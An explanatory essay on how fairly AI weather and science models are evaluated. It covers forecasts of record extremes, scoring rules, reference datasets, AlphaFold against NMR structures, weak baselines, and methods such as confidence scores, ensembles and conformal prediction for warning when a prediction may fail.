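The extremist's forecasts are useless in practice, but they score best on the extreme cases. Forecasters face a dilemma because an honest forecast will look bad to a public that pays attention only to extremes.

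Choosing cases by their outcome can also make forecasts look capped. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) prove that even an ideal average forecast is too low, on average, for outcomes selected because they were high, and that raising the bar for selection makes the shortfall larger or leaves it unchanged. Suppose the possible temperatures follow a normal distribution with an average of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the record is 40 °C. A forecast of 38 °C is right on average across all such days, but it is 3.1 degrees too low on days that break the record, 3.9 too low on days that break it by at least 1 degree, and 4.7 too low on days that break it by at least 2. The shortfall grows in nearly a straight line, like the one Zhang and colleagues found, even though the forecast has no cap.

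The proof weakens the case for a cap, but part of the original finding still holds. A simulation that drew its outcomes at random from the same distribution would also average 38 and fall short by just as much. HRES fell short by much less than the networks did, so the selection of cases can't fully explain the finding.

Zhang and colleagues ran two checks to address the dilemma. First, they shifted each model's forecasts up and down to see how many records it would correctly forecast at each rate of false alarms, and HRES did better than GraphCast throughout. Second, they selected cases in which both models had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred, and HRES had smaller errors. When Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the second check on a coarser grid, which model did better for heat depended on the dataset of past weather they used as the truth.

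### Counting misses and false alarms

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of the dispute, partly because the lead author of the original study co-wrote it. The team compared HRES with Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and a newer network, Aurora, on the records of 2022. They scored all four against the same data and pooled forecasts from one to ten days ahead.

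They report the share of records each model missed and the ratio of forecast records to actual ones. HRES missed 46.89% of heat records and forecast 1.521 times as many as occurred. For every 1,000 actual heat records, it therefore forecast 1,521, of which 531 were right and 990 were false alarms. The same arithmetic for the other models gives:

| Per 1,000 actual records | Heat: caught | Heat: false alarms | Cold: caught | Cold: false alarms | Wind: caught | Wind: false alarms |
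|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 531 | 990 | 513 | 432 | 377 | 617 |
| GraphCast | 301 | 298 | 303 | 178 | 87 | 187 |
| Aurora | 268 | 112 | 353 | 101 | 98 | 55 |
| Pangu-Weather | 184 | 182 | 55 | 41 | 42 | 137 |

HRES catches about twice as many heat records as Aurora and raises nearly nine times as many false alarms. Switching from Aurora to HRES would catch 263 more heat records and add 878 false alarms, or 3.3 for each extra record caught. HRES would be the better choice for a city where missing a record does more than 3.3 times as much harm as a needless warning. For cold and wind records, this ratio is about 2.

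This assumes that the city acts only when a forecast exceeds the record. It could instead act whenever Aurora's forecast comes within a degree of the record, which would catch more records and raise more false alarms. So we can't tell from the table which model's forecasts contain more information about coming extremes.

### Three scores for extremes

Biegert and colleagues scored these forecasts in three ways. The **outcome-weighted squared error** is the squared error averaged over only the records that occurred, so it leaves out false alarms. The original study used the square root of this error as its main measure.

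The **threshold-weighted squared error** covers every case but counts only what happens beyond the record. If $x$ is the forecast and $y$ the outcome, both measured in degrees above the record, the penalty is

$$s(x,y) = \begin{cases} (x-y)^2 & \text{hit: } x>0,\ y>0\\ y^2 & \text{miss: } x\le 0,\ y>0\\ x^2-2xy & \text{false alarm: } x>0,\ y\le 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the record is 40 °C, a forecast of 38 °C followed by an observed 42 °C is a miss, and a forecast of 42 °C followed by an observed 38 °C is a false alarm. Both have an ordinary squared error of 16. The outcome-weighted score is 16 for the miss and 0 for the false alarm. The threshold-weighted score is 4 for the miss and 12 for the false alarm, three times as much. This factor doesn't reflect how much harm real mistakes do. It probably arises because the average remains a best possible forecast under this score,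 and the average seldom exceeds a record. The score therefore still suits networks trained on squared error.

The **threshold-weighted potential score** works with probabilities, and it depends on the idea of a proper score, one that gives the best expected result to a forecaster who reports true probabilities. The simplest example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurs, 0 if not). If a record has a true chance of 30% and the forecaster states $p$, the expected penalty is

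$$0.3(1-p)^2 + 0.7p^2 = (p-0.3)^2 + 0.21$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.3$. Exaggerating the danger makes the expected score worse, and so does playing it down. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, adds up this penalty over every possible temperature $z$:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\right)^2 dz$$

Here $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most $z$, and the term in bold is 1 if the observed temperature was at most $z$ and 0 otherwise. Starting the integral at the old record concentrates the score on extremes. The score still counts false alarms, and it stays proper because the record was fixed before anyone knew the outcome.

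HRES and these networks give single numbers, so the team first had to turn those numbers into probabilities. For each place and lead time, a statistical procedure uses all of a model's forecasts and the actual outcomes to assign a probability distribution to each forecast. It picks the distributions that give the best possible score, provided that a higher forecast never gets a lower distribution. A model that was always exactly 5 degrees too cold would therefore get a perfect score. The score measures how much information a forecast contains, which may be more than a person reading it would get. It also somewhat overstates every model's performance, because the procedure is fitted to the same outcomes used for scoring.

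| Score | Ranking on the records of 2022 |
|---|---|
| Outcome-weighted squared error | HRES generally best at every lead time, Pangu-Weather generally worst |
| Threshold-weighted squared error | Aurora generally best, HRES far behind all three networks in longer forecasts |
| Threshold-weighted potential score | No overall winner. Aurora and GraphCast beat HRES on cold records in medium and long forecasts, the models converge on wind, and Pangu-Weather is generally worst |

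Biegert and colleagues also split the threshold-weighted squared error into one part for how informative the forecasts are and another for systematic error, such as forecasting records too often. HRES, GraphCast and Aurora were about equally informative, and most of the difference between their scores came from systematic error. False alarms made up 86% of HRES's total penalty for heat. Which model scores best on records therefore depends largely on how often each model forecasts one and on which mistakes the score penalises. A few months earlier, in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) had applied the potential score to forecasts for 2020 and found GraphCast and FuXi more informative than HRES about extremes in most settings.

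### Ensembles against an ensemble

If every system issues an ensemble, the comparison doesn't require converting single numbers into probabilities. Two studies from October 2026 compared AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over land in 2022.

Wessel and colleagues studied how two Google networks, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, forecast heat. Three days ahead, the networks' Brier scores for record heat were 24% and 21% better than the physics-based ensemble's. Depending on lead time, 39% to 45% of the heat records were hotter than all 50 of the physics-based ensemble's forecasts, and 9% to 17% were hotter than all of WeatherNext 2's. The temperature in London on 19 July 2022 was above all 50 physics-based forecasts made 12 hours before.

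Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind, using the CRPS for values beyond the old record. Two days ahead, all four beat the physics-based ensemble on temperature, by 18% to 34% for heat and 34% to 41% for cold. At ten days, the gains shrank to between 2% and 10% for heat and between 9% and 17% for cold. For wind, three of the ensembles were 16% to 19% better than the physics-based one at two days, but a small version of GenCast was 29% worse. For wind far beyond the record, two more ensembles fell slightly behind the physics-based one at ten days.

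They also tested how the ensembles do as events exceed the record by larger margins, measured in standard deviations of the month's highest temperature from year to year. The networks' lead on heat grew with the margin, to between 55% and 62% at two standard deviations beyond the record. But only 28 of the 5,129 cases that broke the record went that far, and some of the 28 probably came from the same heatwave.

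Much of the gain in forecasting heat came from times when no record was broken. Such times accounted for 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement two days ahead, and its forecasts of actual heat records were about 3% worse than the physics-based ensemble's. Fewer false alarms help people who have to act on warnings, but they are weaker evidence that a network can forecast unprecedented heat. The evidence for cold is stronger, because all four networks improved forecasts of the deepest cold records.

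### Which record of the weather?

All these scores require a correct value for every grid cell, and no thermometer network covers the planet that densely. Researchers therefore use reference data, such as ERA5, that come partly from a physics model. ERA5 has a grid of about 31 kilometres. The main alternative to ERA5 is the operational analysis, the estimate of the current atmosphere from which HRES starts. ECMWF makes it with the latest version of its model on a 9-kilometre grid.

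ERA5 and the operational analysis differ most in mountains and along coasts. If the ground in a coarse grid cell is 500 metres higher than in a fine one, the air there will be about 3 °C colder, which is enough to determine whether a temperature counts as a record. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 for 2022 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 were in both.

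Van Velthoven and colleagues scored the single forecasts for 2020 against each reference in turn, keeping the forecasts and the selected records the same. The table below shows the typical error (root mean square) two days ahead.

| Records | Right answer taken from | HRES | GraphCast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat (°C) | ERA5 | 2.27 | 1.42 |
| | Operational analysis | 0.87 | 1.40 |
| Cold (°C) | ERA5 | 2.51 | 2.00 |
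| | Operational analysis | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| Wind (metres per second) | ERA5 | 1.35 | 1.59 |
| | Operational analysis | 1.16 | 1.51 |

For temperature, GraphCast scores better than HRES against ERA5, which it was trained on, and HRES scores better against the operational analysis, which it starts from. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues scored each model against its own reference, a common practice meant to avoid penalising either for differences between the datasets. For heat, this table therefore compares HRES's 0.87 with GraphCast's 1.42. They also compared HRES with versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather built for operational use, scoring all of them against the operational analysis. HRES still scored better, but that reference favours it.

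HRES has smaller errors than GraphCast on record-breaking winds, whichever reference dataset is used. This part of the original finding has held up best, although when both models forecast a record, GraphCast's wind errors were smaller against ERA5.

AI ensembles' scores also depend on the reference dataset. WeatherNext 2 and the operational GenCast, which had further training on the operational analysis, lost most of their advantage over the physics-based ensemble when Wessel and colleagues scored them against ERA5, and at some lead times they fell behind. A GenCast trained only on ERA5 clearly beat the physics-based ensemble against ERA5 but was the worst system against the operational analysis. Because the two datasets gave conflicting results, the team also scored the forecasts against records from 5,778 weather stations. There, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 10% better than the physics-based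 ensemble's at three days and 19% better at three and a half days. This is the most persuasive result in the dispute, although it covers only heat in a single year and ECMWF also feeds station measurements into both reference datasets.

### Too many records or too few?

The two October studies seem to contradict each other about how often the physics-based ensemble forecasts heat records. Wessel and colleagues report that it forecasts them too rarely, with 1.48 records occurring for each one forecast. Van Velthoven and colleagues report that it forecasts them far too often, but they use the inverse ratio, with 8.31 records forecast for each one that occurred. Expressed as forecasts per record that occurred, the figure from Wessel and colleagues is 0.68.

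That leaves 0.68 against 8.31, but the two figures cover different events and were calculated under different conditions. The 0.68 covers every heat record, forecast three days ahead, on a fine grid and checked against the operational analysis. The 8.31 covers only temperatures more than two standard deviations beyond the record, forecast two days ahead, on a coarse grid and checked against ERA5.

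An ensemble can easily forecast too few ordinary records and too many extraordinary ones. Wessel and colleagues found that the physics-based ensemble's forecasts are too close together and often too cool, so in most places it underestimates the probability of a record. In other places, its typical hot day may be hotter than ERA5's. A small warm offset matters more at higher thresholds. If temperatures follow a normal distribution and the model runs half a standard deviation too warm, it forecasts values more than two standard deviations above the true mean about three times too often, and values more than four above it about seven times too often. Where temperatures hardly vary from year to year, as in much of the tropics, half a standard deviation may be a fraction of a degree.

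Van Velthoven and colleagues say this mismatch may explain part of the networks' growing lead on deep heat records. Changing the reference would not remove the surplus, since the operational analysis contains even fewer of these deep cases over land (21). The depth of the records is therefore probably the main reason the two studies disagree.

### When the reference structure is wrong

Reference data in biology are also partly calculated. Some of the structures that researchers have used to test AlphaFold come from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which records radio signals from atomic nuclei in a dissolved protein. Researchers can tell from some of these signals which atoms are close together. A program then searches for shapes that fit both this information and general rules about how proteins are built, and usually produces about 20 slightly different models.

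In the 2020 CASP contest, AlphaFold 2 scored below 70 out of 100 on only 5 of 93 targets, and two of those five had NMR reference structures. On one of the two, T1029, the best prediction by any team scored just 45. Fowler and Williamson (2022), in *The accuracy of protein structures in solution determined by AlphaFold and NMR*, explain that the list of signals behind the reference structure had left out many that were in the measurements. When researchers restored these signals and recalculated the structure with AlphaFold's predictions as a guide, the result was very similar to AlphaFold's answer, which means the contest had marked good predictions as failures.

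To find out how common this is, Fowler and Williamson used a test they had developed that doesn't treat either structure as the right answer. It compares the rigidity of each part of a protein, measured directly from certain NMR signals, with the rigidity a program calculates from a proposed structure. The closer the two agree, the higher the structure scores, on a scale from 0 to 200. Across 904 human proteins, AlphaFold's structures scored 28 points higher on average than the NMR structures. AlphaFold's structure scored at least 50 points higher for 30% of the proteins. The NMR structure did so for 2%, often because part of the protein was flexible.

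The average slightly overstates AlphaFold's lead, because it compares one prediction with the mean of about 20 NMR models of uneven quality. Against the best NMR model for each protein, the lead was only 2 points. The test also measures rigidity, so a structure could score well with some atoms in the wrong place. Still, *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* reaches a similar conclusion from other NMR signals. For small, fairly rigid proteins, AlphaFold's models fitted the measurements at least as well as the structures experts had built from those measurements.

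Crystallography gave the opposite result. The published models that Terwilliger and colleagues examined fitted the X-ray data much better than AlphaFold's predictions did. Both studies compared structures with the measurements, which was more informative than comparing one structure with another. Independent evidence comes from inside cells, where chemists can link parts of a protein that lie close together and then check whether a predicted structure allows those links. According to *AlphaFold two years on*, in one such study of human cells, high-confidence AlphaFold models of proteins without an experimental structure were consistent with 92% of the links, compared with 89% to 99% for experimental structures.

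Using AlphaFold to correct reference structures creates a new risk that a later network will score well by agreeing with AlphaFold. Fowler and Williamson don't think this risk rules out such corrections, since every NMR calculation already relies on prior knowledge about proteins. Their view is reasonable as long as the measurements can override the prediction. But people who test other networks against the reference structures should know which structures were corrected using AlphaFold.

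### Weak baselines

A comparison can also be unfair because the simulation is poor. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed papers that used machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow and related problems faster than standard methods. Of the 76 papers that claimed to outperform a standard method, they judged that 60 (79%) had used a weak one for the comparison. Only four papers reported that machine learning had done worse.

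McGreivy and Hakim propose two rules. The first is to compare methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. Suppose a simulation on a grid 256 cells wide takes 100 seconds and has an error of 0.01%, while a network trained on its output takes 1 second and has an error of 3%. The network is 100 times faster than the simulation at that resolution. On a grid 32 cells wide, the simulation's cells are 8 times wider and its time steps can be 8 times longer, so in two dimensions it needs $8^3 = 512$ times less computing and takes about 0.2 seconds. If the method is second-order, its error grows by a factor of $8^2 = 64$, to 0.64%. The coarse simulation is then about five times faster than the network and nearly five times more accurate. McGreivy and Hakim point out that without this rule, one could show that a method is far faster than itself, simply by comparing a coarse-grid run with a fine-grid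 one.

McGreivy and Hakim's other rule is to choose an efficient standard method for the problem, which takes expertise that machine-learning researchers may not have. They repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger standard methods. In nine cases the stronger method was at least 100 times faster than the one in the original paper, and in seven it beat the network. Papers with fair comparisons also tended to report smaller gains.

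Weather networks match or beat a leading simulation in both accuracy and speed, so they don't break the first rule in this way. But weather researchers have since raised a version of the second objection. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* points out that studies usually compare networks with a simulation's raw output, although forecasting centres correct that output statistically before publishing it.

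Wessel and colleagues included such a correction in their study of heat. For each grid cell and lead time, they used the physics-based ensemble's forecasts from 2018 and 2019 to fit six numbers that adjust its average and spread. This reduced the share of records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble from 39–45% to 9–16%, about the same as for the networks. The corrected ensemble forecast about 1.4 times as many records as occurred, but its Brier score for records was still 14% better than the raw ensemble's. WeatherNext 2's lead therefore shrinks from 24% over the raw ensemble to about 12% over the corrected one.

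## Can a predictor signal that it is about to fail?

A forecaster cannot tell from a network's average score whether tonight's forecast is one of the bad ones. If there were a reliable warning before the network failed, people could use its predictions whenever no warning appeared, and the lack of an explanation would matter much less.

People use four kinds of evidence to judge whether a prediction is likely to fail: the network's own confidence score, disagreement among several predictions, error margins calculated from past cases, and rules about how close a new case must be to the training data. All four are easier to trust on cases similar to the training data, where people need warnings least.

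### AlphaFold's confidence scores

AlphaFold gives every amino acid a score from 0 to 100 called pLDDT, short for "predicted local distance difference test". *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* describes the underlying test. The test takes every pair of atoms that lie close together in the experimental structure and compares the distance between them with the distance in the prediction. It calculates the share of distances that are right to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 angstroms, then averages the four shares. If two atoms are 8 angstroms apart in the experiment and 9.5 in the prediction, the pair fails the two stricter limits and passes the two looser ones, so it counts as half right.

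This test requires an experimental structure, so a small extra part of the network was trained to estimate the result, called the pLDDT, from the network's internal features. The correct results for training came from crystal structures. The pLDDT is itself a learned prediction, and it will be right about a new protein only if the same features go with the same errors as in training. According to *Protocol for deriving distance restraints from AlphaFold*, a score above 90 means high confidence in the backbone and side chains, and 70 to 90 means that the backbone is generally good but the side chains are less so. Between 50 and 70 the prediction may be wrong, and below 50 the chain may have no fixed shape.

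The test compares only nearby atoms, so AlphaFold also gives a predicted aligned error for every pair of amino acids. This is its estimate, in angstroms, of how far one amino acid would be from its true position if the predicted and true structures were lined up at the other. For a protein with two compact domains joined by a flexible link, AlphaFold could get each domain right but set them at the wrong angle. The pLDDT could still be above 90 throughout both domains, and the biologist could tell that the angle was unreliable only from a large predicted aligned error between them.

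Low scores are often justified. In the organisms that biologists study most, 30% to 40% of amino acids have a pLDDT below 70, and many of these are in stretches of protein that naturally have no fixed shape. High scores on bad structures are more worrying. In *Fold or flop*, Sarti and Cazals (2026) checked AlphaFold 2's predictions for human proteins with their own score, which is based on how tightly the amino acids pack together. In 3,711 of 23,393 predictions (16%), at least a tenth of the amino acids had a pLDDT of 70 or more but a very poor packing score. Most of these amino acids were in long, bent helices.

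These disagreements between two scores are not confirmed errors, and Sarti and Cazals trained their score partly on shapes that their own geometric rules had labelled implausible. But they also examined 273 proteins in which experiments had found regions without a fixed shape. In the worst-affected groups, AlphaFold predicted a regular structure, usually a long helix, for as much as 80% of the amino acids in those regions. Some of these regions may form a helix when they bind a partner, so not every case is necessarily a mistake.

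Proteins with more than one fold are a harder test. Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, generated over 280,000 structures for 92 such proteins and found both known folds for only 32 of them. One of their methods, AF-cluster, gives AlphaFold 2 small groups of related sequences to make its predictions more varied. About 30% of the resulting structures matched neither known fold, but among the highest-ranked structures the share was nearly 70%. A biologist who kept only the most confident predictions would have more than doubled the proportion of wrong ones. (A few might be real shapes that nobody has observed, although the team knew of no evidence for this.)

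AlphaFold 2's confidence scores were misleading even though both folds of all 92 proteins were probably in its training data. It predicted the more stable of a protein's two folds better, and with higher confidence, only half the time, which is no better than chance. This is evidence against the idea that its confidence works as an energy function, at least for these proteins. *Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction* describes a related weakness in AlphaFold 3, which can fail on a protein whose relatives in the training data fold differently.

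A score can rank predictions well without being a probability. AlphaFold's ipTM, its confidence score for how two proteins fit together, runs from 0 to 1, but a score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean an 80% chance of being right. Sagadinov, Viliuga and Elofsson (2026), in *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*, converted the scores into probabilities by looking up how often past predictions with similar scores had succeeded. This worked well on complexes like those in the lookup data. On 304 complexes from another source, the converted scores were worse than the raw ones at two of three quality thresholds. Refitting the conversion on about 30 complexes with known structures from the new source was enough to make the converted scores better than the raw ones at all three thresholds.

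### When several predictions agree

Another way to get a warning is to train several networks on the same task, with different random starting values or different samples of the data, and see how far their answers differ. Suppose the right answer is $y$ and network $s$ predicts $y + b + e_s$, where $b$ is an error that all the networks share and $e_s$ is an error of its own. Its distance from the average prediction is

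$$(y + b + e_s) - (y + b + \bar{e}) = e_s - \bar{e}$$

where $\bar{e}$ is the average of the individual errors. The shared error has cancelled out. Using the spread as a warning therefore assumes that shared errors are small, or at least that they grow when the individual ones do.

Chemists have tested this assumption on machine-learned interatomic potentials, which are networks that predict the energy of a material's atoms and the forces on them. A simulation needs these values at every step. Quantum-mechanical calculations provide them accurately but slowly, and a network trained on such calculations is much faster. Researchers can check the network's predictions for almost any small arrangement of atoms by running the quantum-mechanical calculation.

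Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, built ensembles of 100 force models for carbon in four ways. They then compressed and stretched diamond, graphite and graphene (a single layer of graphite) beyond the training data. The spread of the ensembles' predictions at first rose more slowly than the error, then levelled off or shrank further out while the error kept growing. On diamond, most of the right answers lay outside the ensemble's range, and the predicted energy flattened as the crystal stretched, when it should have risen. A more modern type of network behaved similarly. Kurniawan and colleagues tested two explanations for the shrinking spread, but neither fully accounted for it.

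The warning can be weak even without extreme conditions. In *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Mehdi, Cho and Isayev (2026) ran four force models on 3.76 million molecules held out of training. The rank correlation between the spread of the models' predictions and their error was only 0.229, where 1 would be perfect. When they used the spread to label predictions reliable or unreliable, 57.6% of the labels were right, compared with 60% if every prediction had been called reliable. That comparison is slightly harsh, because they labelled half the predictions unreliable when only 40% were. Labelling a random half unreliable would have been right 50% of the time, so the spread did contain some information.

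Mehdi and colleagues did better with a small classifier that uses one network's internal features to estimate whether a prediction is reliable. It was right 71.6% of the time overall, and 93.2% on the quarter of molecules where it was most certain. But because the classifier learned from past errors, it may have the same problem as pLDDT on a new kind of molecule.

Comparing models with different training data can expose an error that copies of one model would share. *MLIP Detective* (Okuno, Charoenphakdee and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to propose physically motivated ways a force model might fail and to test them with simulations that needed little compute. These tests showed that, for some molecules containing oxygen or fluorine, a widely used model predicted a higher energy when the molecule was attached to a surface than when the two were apart. Comparison with other models suggested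 that the error came from the training data.

Agreement is a better guide for co-folding models, which can place a small molecule differently each time they run. Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*, took 25 answers per case from each of seven models. For each predicted position, they measured the distance to the three most similar ones among the other 24. This gives 75 distances per case, $d_1$ to $d_{75}$, in angstroms. Their score is the average of a mark that falls from 1 to 0 as a distance grows from 0 to 2 angstroms:

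$$S = \frac{1}{75}\sum_{k=1}^{75}\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d_k}{2}\right)$$

If all the positions are identical, $S$ is 1. If every neighbour is 0.5 angstroms away, $S$ is 0.75, and if none is within 2 angstroms, $S$ is 0.

They then measured how often a correct prediction would score higher than a wrong one, if one of each were picked at random. This happened 87% of the time for the agreement score and 76% for ipTM, the model's own confidence score. Agreement also beat several measures of similarity to the training data. Perhaps it works better here than for force models because a small molecule can be put in many wrong places, so predictions tend to scatter when the model has no good basis for them. But when all 25 positions were within half an angstrom of one another, about 7% of them were still wrong.

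### A margin with a guarantee

Conformal prediction turns past errors into a margin that comes with a mathematical guarantee. It works with any predictor, because it uses only predictions and outcomes. For a margin that should contain the right answer 90% of the time:

1. Collect 99 calibration cases with known answers that played no part in training.
2. Run the predictor on them and sort the 99 errors by size.
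3. Take the 90th smallest error as the margin, and give each new prediction as plus or minus that amount.

Suppose the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that all orderings of the 100 cases are equally likely. Its error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The right answer lies within the margin if the new error is among the 90 smallest, which has a 90% chance. With $n$ calibration cases and a permitted failure rate of $\alpha$, the margin is the calibration error with rank $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. The argument doesn't depend on how the network works or what distribution its errors follow.

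It does depend on exchangeability, which an unfamiliar case lacks. Suppose the errors follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so that the chance of an error below $q$ is $1 - e^{-q}$. The margin will then be close to the value that satisfies

$$1 - e^{-q} = 0.9, \qquad \text{so} \quad q = \ln 10 \approx 2.30$$

If errors are twice as large on the new cases, the chance that one falls within this margin is

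$$1 - e^{-q/2} = 1 - \sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.68$$

Coverage has dropped from 90% to about 68%. The printed margin is still 2.30, and the label next to it still reads 90%.

In *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty*, Srivastava and Kassetty (2026) measured a drop of this kind. They predicted how readily molecules dissolve in fat, using decision trees rather than a neural network, and tested on molecules with new scaffolds (core ring structures). Margins calibrated on familiar scaffolds contained the right answer 84.1% of the time. To get valid margins, they needed laboratory measurements of molecules with new scaffolds. Calibrating on 428 such molecules raised the figure to 90.4%, with the same predictor and test molecules.

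*SteelAgent* (2026) reports a much larger drop. Its 90% margins for steel strength covered only 37.6% of cases when the developers left one whole data source out of training. Across their tests, coverage ranged from 37.6% to 91.0%, while the average width varied by only about 15%, so an engineer could not have told the unreliable margins from the reliable ones by their width. But coverage doesn't always fall. In *Adaptive Individual Uncertainty under Out-Of-Distribution Shift with Expert-Routed Conformal Prediction* (2025), ordinary conformal margins with a 90% target covered about 91% of cases on new scaffolds. The guarantee no longer holds for new scaffolds, but coverage falls only if the errors grow.

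Even when the guarantee holds, it applies only to the average across all cases. If a tenth of cases are rare, a method that covers 95% of common cases and 45% of rare ones still reaches 90% overall. Srivastava and Kassetty found a smaller gap when predicting whether molecules pass from the blood into the brain. On a random test set, coverage was 93% overall but 79% for the minority of molecules that don't get through. Calibrating each group separately can fix this if someone knows which groups to separate.

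### Reweighting the past

If the new cases are a different mixture of the same kinds of case, past errors can still provide a valid margin. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each calibration case a weight

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

which is how much more common inputs like $x$ are among the new cases than among the old ones. They then sort the errors as before, but add up weights instead of counting cases, and stop at 90% of the total.

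Suppose 89 of 99 calibration days were calm and 10 stormy, and half of the days to come will be stormy. Each calm day gets a weight of about 0.56 and each stormy day a weight of about 5, so the errors on ten stormy days largely determine the margin. A standard formula for the effective number of cases gives

$$\hat{n} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} \approx 36$$

so the 99 days now provide about as much information as 36 would. The calculation also includes the new day itself, as though its error were infinite. If only one calibration day had been stormy, a new stormy day would make up about a third of the total weight, and the method would return an infinite margin. This is a sensible warning, but the method can give it only if someone has supplied the right weights.

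Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on measurements of noise from aircraft wings. Ordinary 90% margins covered 90.2% of similar cases, but only 82.2% after they changed the mix of test cases. Reweighting brought coverage back to 90.8%, but they knew the exact weights because they had made the change themselves.

In practice, people must estimate the weights by comparing old inputs with new ones, which is difficult when each input has thousands of dimensions. *KMM-CP* (2026) makes the estimates more stable for molecules by leaving out new cases that have too little support in the calibration data, so unfamiliar molecules get no margin. Reweighting also assumes that identical inputs lead to the same range of outcomes as before. If errors doubled because of something not included in the inputs, the weights would stay the same and coverage would still fall to 68%.

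### Applicability domains

Regulators had to deal with this problem long before deep learning. For decades, chemists have predicted whether a substance is toxic from its structure, partly to avoid testing on animals. In 2004 the member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed on five principles for judging such models for regulatory use. A model should have a defined endpoint (the effect it predicts), an unambiguous algorithm, a defined domain of applicability (the range of substances for which its predictions should be reliable), appropriate measures of fit, robustness and predictive power, and, "if possible", a mechanistic interpretation. Developers are therefore expected to define the domain of applicability for every model, even if they can't explain why the model works.

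Many definitions of the domain use distance. A program describes each molecule by a fingerprint, a list of the small chemical fragments it contains. The Tanimoto similarity of two molecules is the number of fragments they share divided by the number found in at least one of them. If one has 40 fragments, the other has 50, and they share 30, the similarity is 30/60, or 0.5. A simple rule rejects any new molecule whose similarity to its closest training example is below a chosen threshold. The rule relies on similar molecules having similar properties, but chemists know many exceptions, called activity cliffs, where a small change in structure has a large effect.

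An input's distance from the training data can identify extreme cases. *Foundation interatomic potentials capture structural disorder in metallic glasses* (2026) ranked 647 test structures by how common their features were in the training data of a learned force model. Errors rose sharply for the lowest-ranked structures, all of which researchers had artificially expanded or compressed. In the carbon experiments, the compressed graphite also lay outside the training data on a map of atomic environments, so a distance rule might have warned of the errors when the ensemble did not. However, Kurniawan and colleagues drew that map to explain the errors, not to predict them.

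Milder novelty is harder to use as a warning. In Srivastava and Kassetty's tests, the correlation between error and distance from the training data was 0.22 for fat-solubility predictions and 0.04 for blood–brain predictions. They also simulated a search for the most fat-soluble molecules in which a chemist could test only 124 of 832. Choosing the molecules with the highest predictions gave a success rate of 61.5%. Discarding the least familiar fifth first gave 60.7%, no clear difference, and discarding the fifth with the widest margins gave 59.1%. The widest margins mostly marked molecules whose closest known analogues had widely varying properties, and had little to do with novelty. The conformal step couldn't change which margins were widest, because it added the same amount to each.

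Someone also has to choose the measure of distance. A drop in accuracy on unfamiliar binding pockets showed up when similarity was measured by pocket, but not when it was measured by sequence. Knowing a mechanism can help with this choice. For example, many substances cause skin allergies by reacting with proteins in the skin, so a toxicologist can define a domain by type of chemical reaction as well as by overall resemblance. The optional fifth principle can therefore help in meeting the third.

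### Two error rates from the same data

All four kinds of warning rely on an assumption about how new cases relate to old ones, and better statistics cannot remove the need for one. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proved this for predictors that sort cases into categories. Suppose someone knows everything about the old cases and everything about the new cases except the right answers. They can work out an arbitrary predictor's accuracy on the new cases only if their assumptions let them determine how the right answers there depend on the inputs.

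For example, suppose a rule calls a molecule toxic if it contains a certain chemical group. In an old set of 1,000 molecules, 600 have the group, and the rule is wrong about 200 of the 1,000. In a new set of the same size, 840 have the group, and nobody has tested the new molecules for toxicity. The table shows two possibilities.

| Molecules | Toxic, with group | Harmless, with group | Toxic, without group | Harmless, without group | Error rate |
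|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old set | 450 | 150 | 50 | 350 | 20% |
| New set, if the group is as good a sign of toxicity as before | 630 | 210 | 20 | 140 | 23% |
| New set, if toxic and harmless molecules each have the group as often as before | 810 | 30 | 90 | 70 | 12% |

Both possibilities have 840 molecules with the group and 160 without, so a chemist cannot tell from the untested molecules which is true. Statisticians call the first covariate shift and the second label shift. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a reweighting method for each, but the chemist has to know which shift has occurred. If the chemist can assume neither, the error rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

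The theorem rules out a method that works for every kind of change, but warnings can still be useful. Garg and colleagues themselves propose a method that sets a confidence threshold so that the share of old cases below it equals the error rate on those cases. The share of new cases below the same threshold is then the estimated error rate on the new cases. On a range of image and text datasets, this method estimated accuracy two to four times more precisely than earlier ones. The researchers say it must fail for some kinds of change, which matters most when nobody knows what kind to expect.

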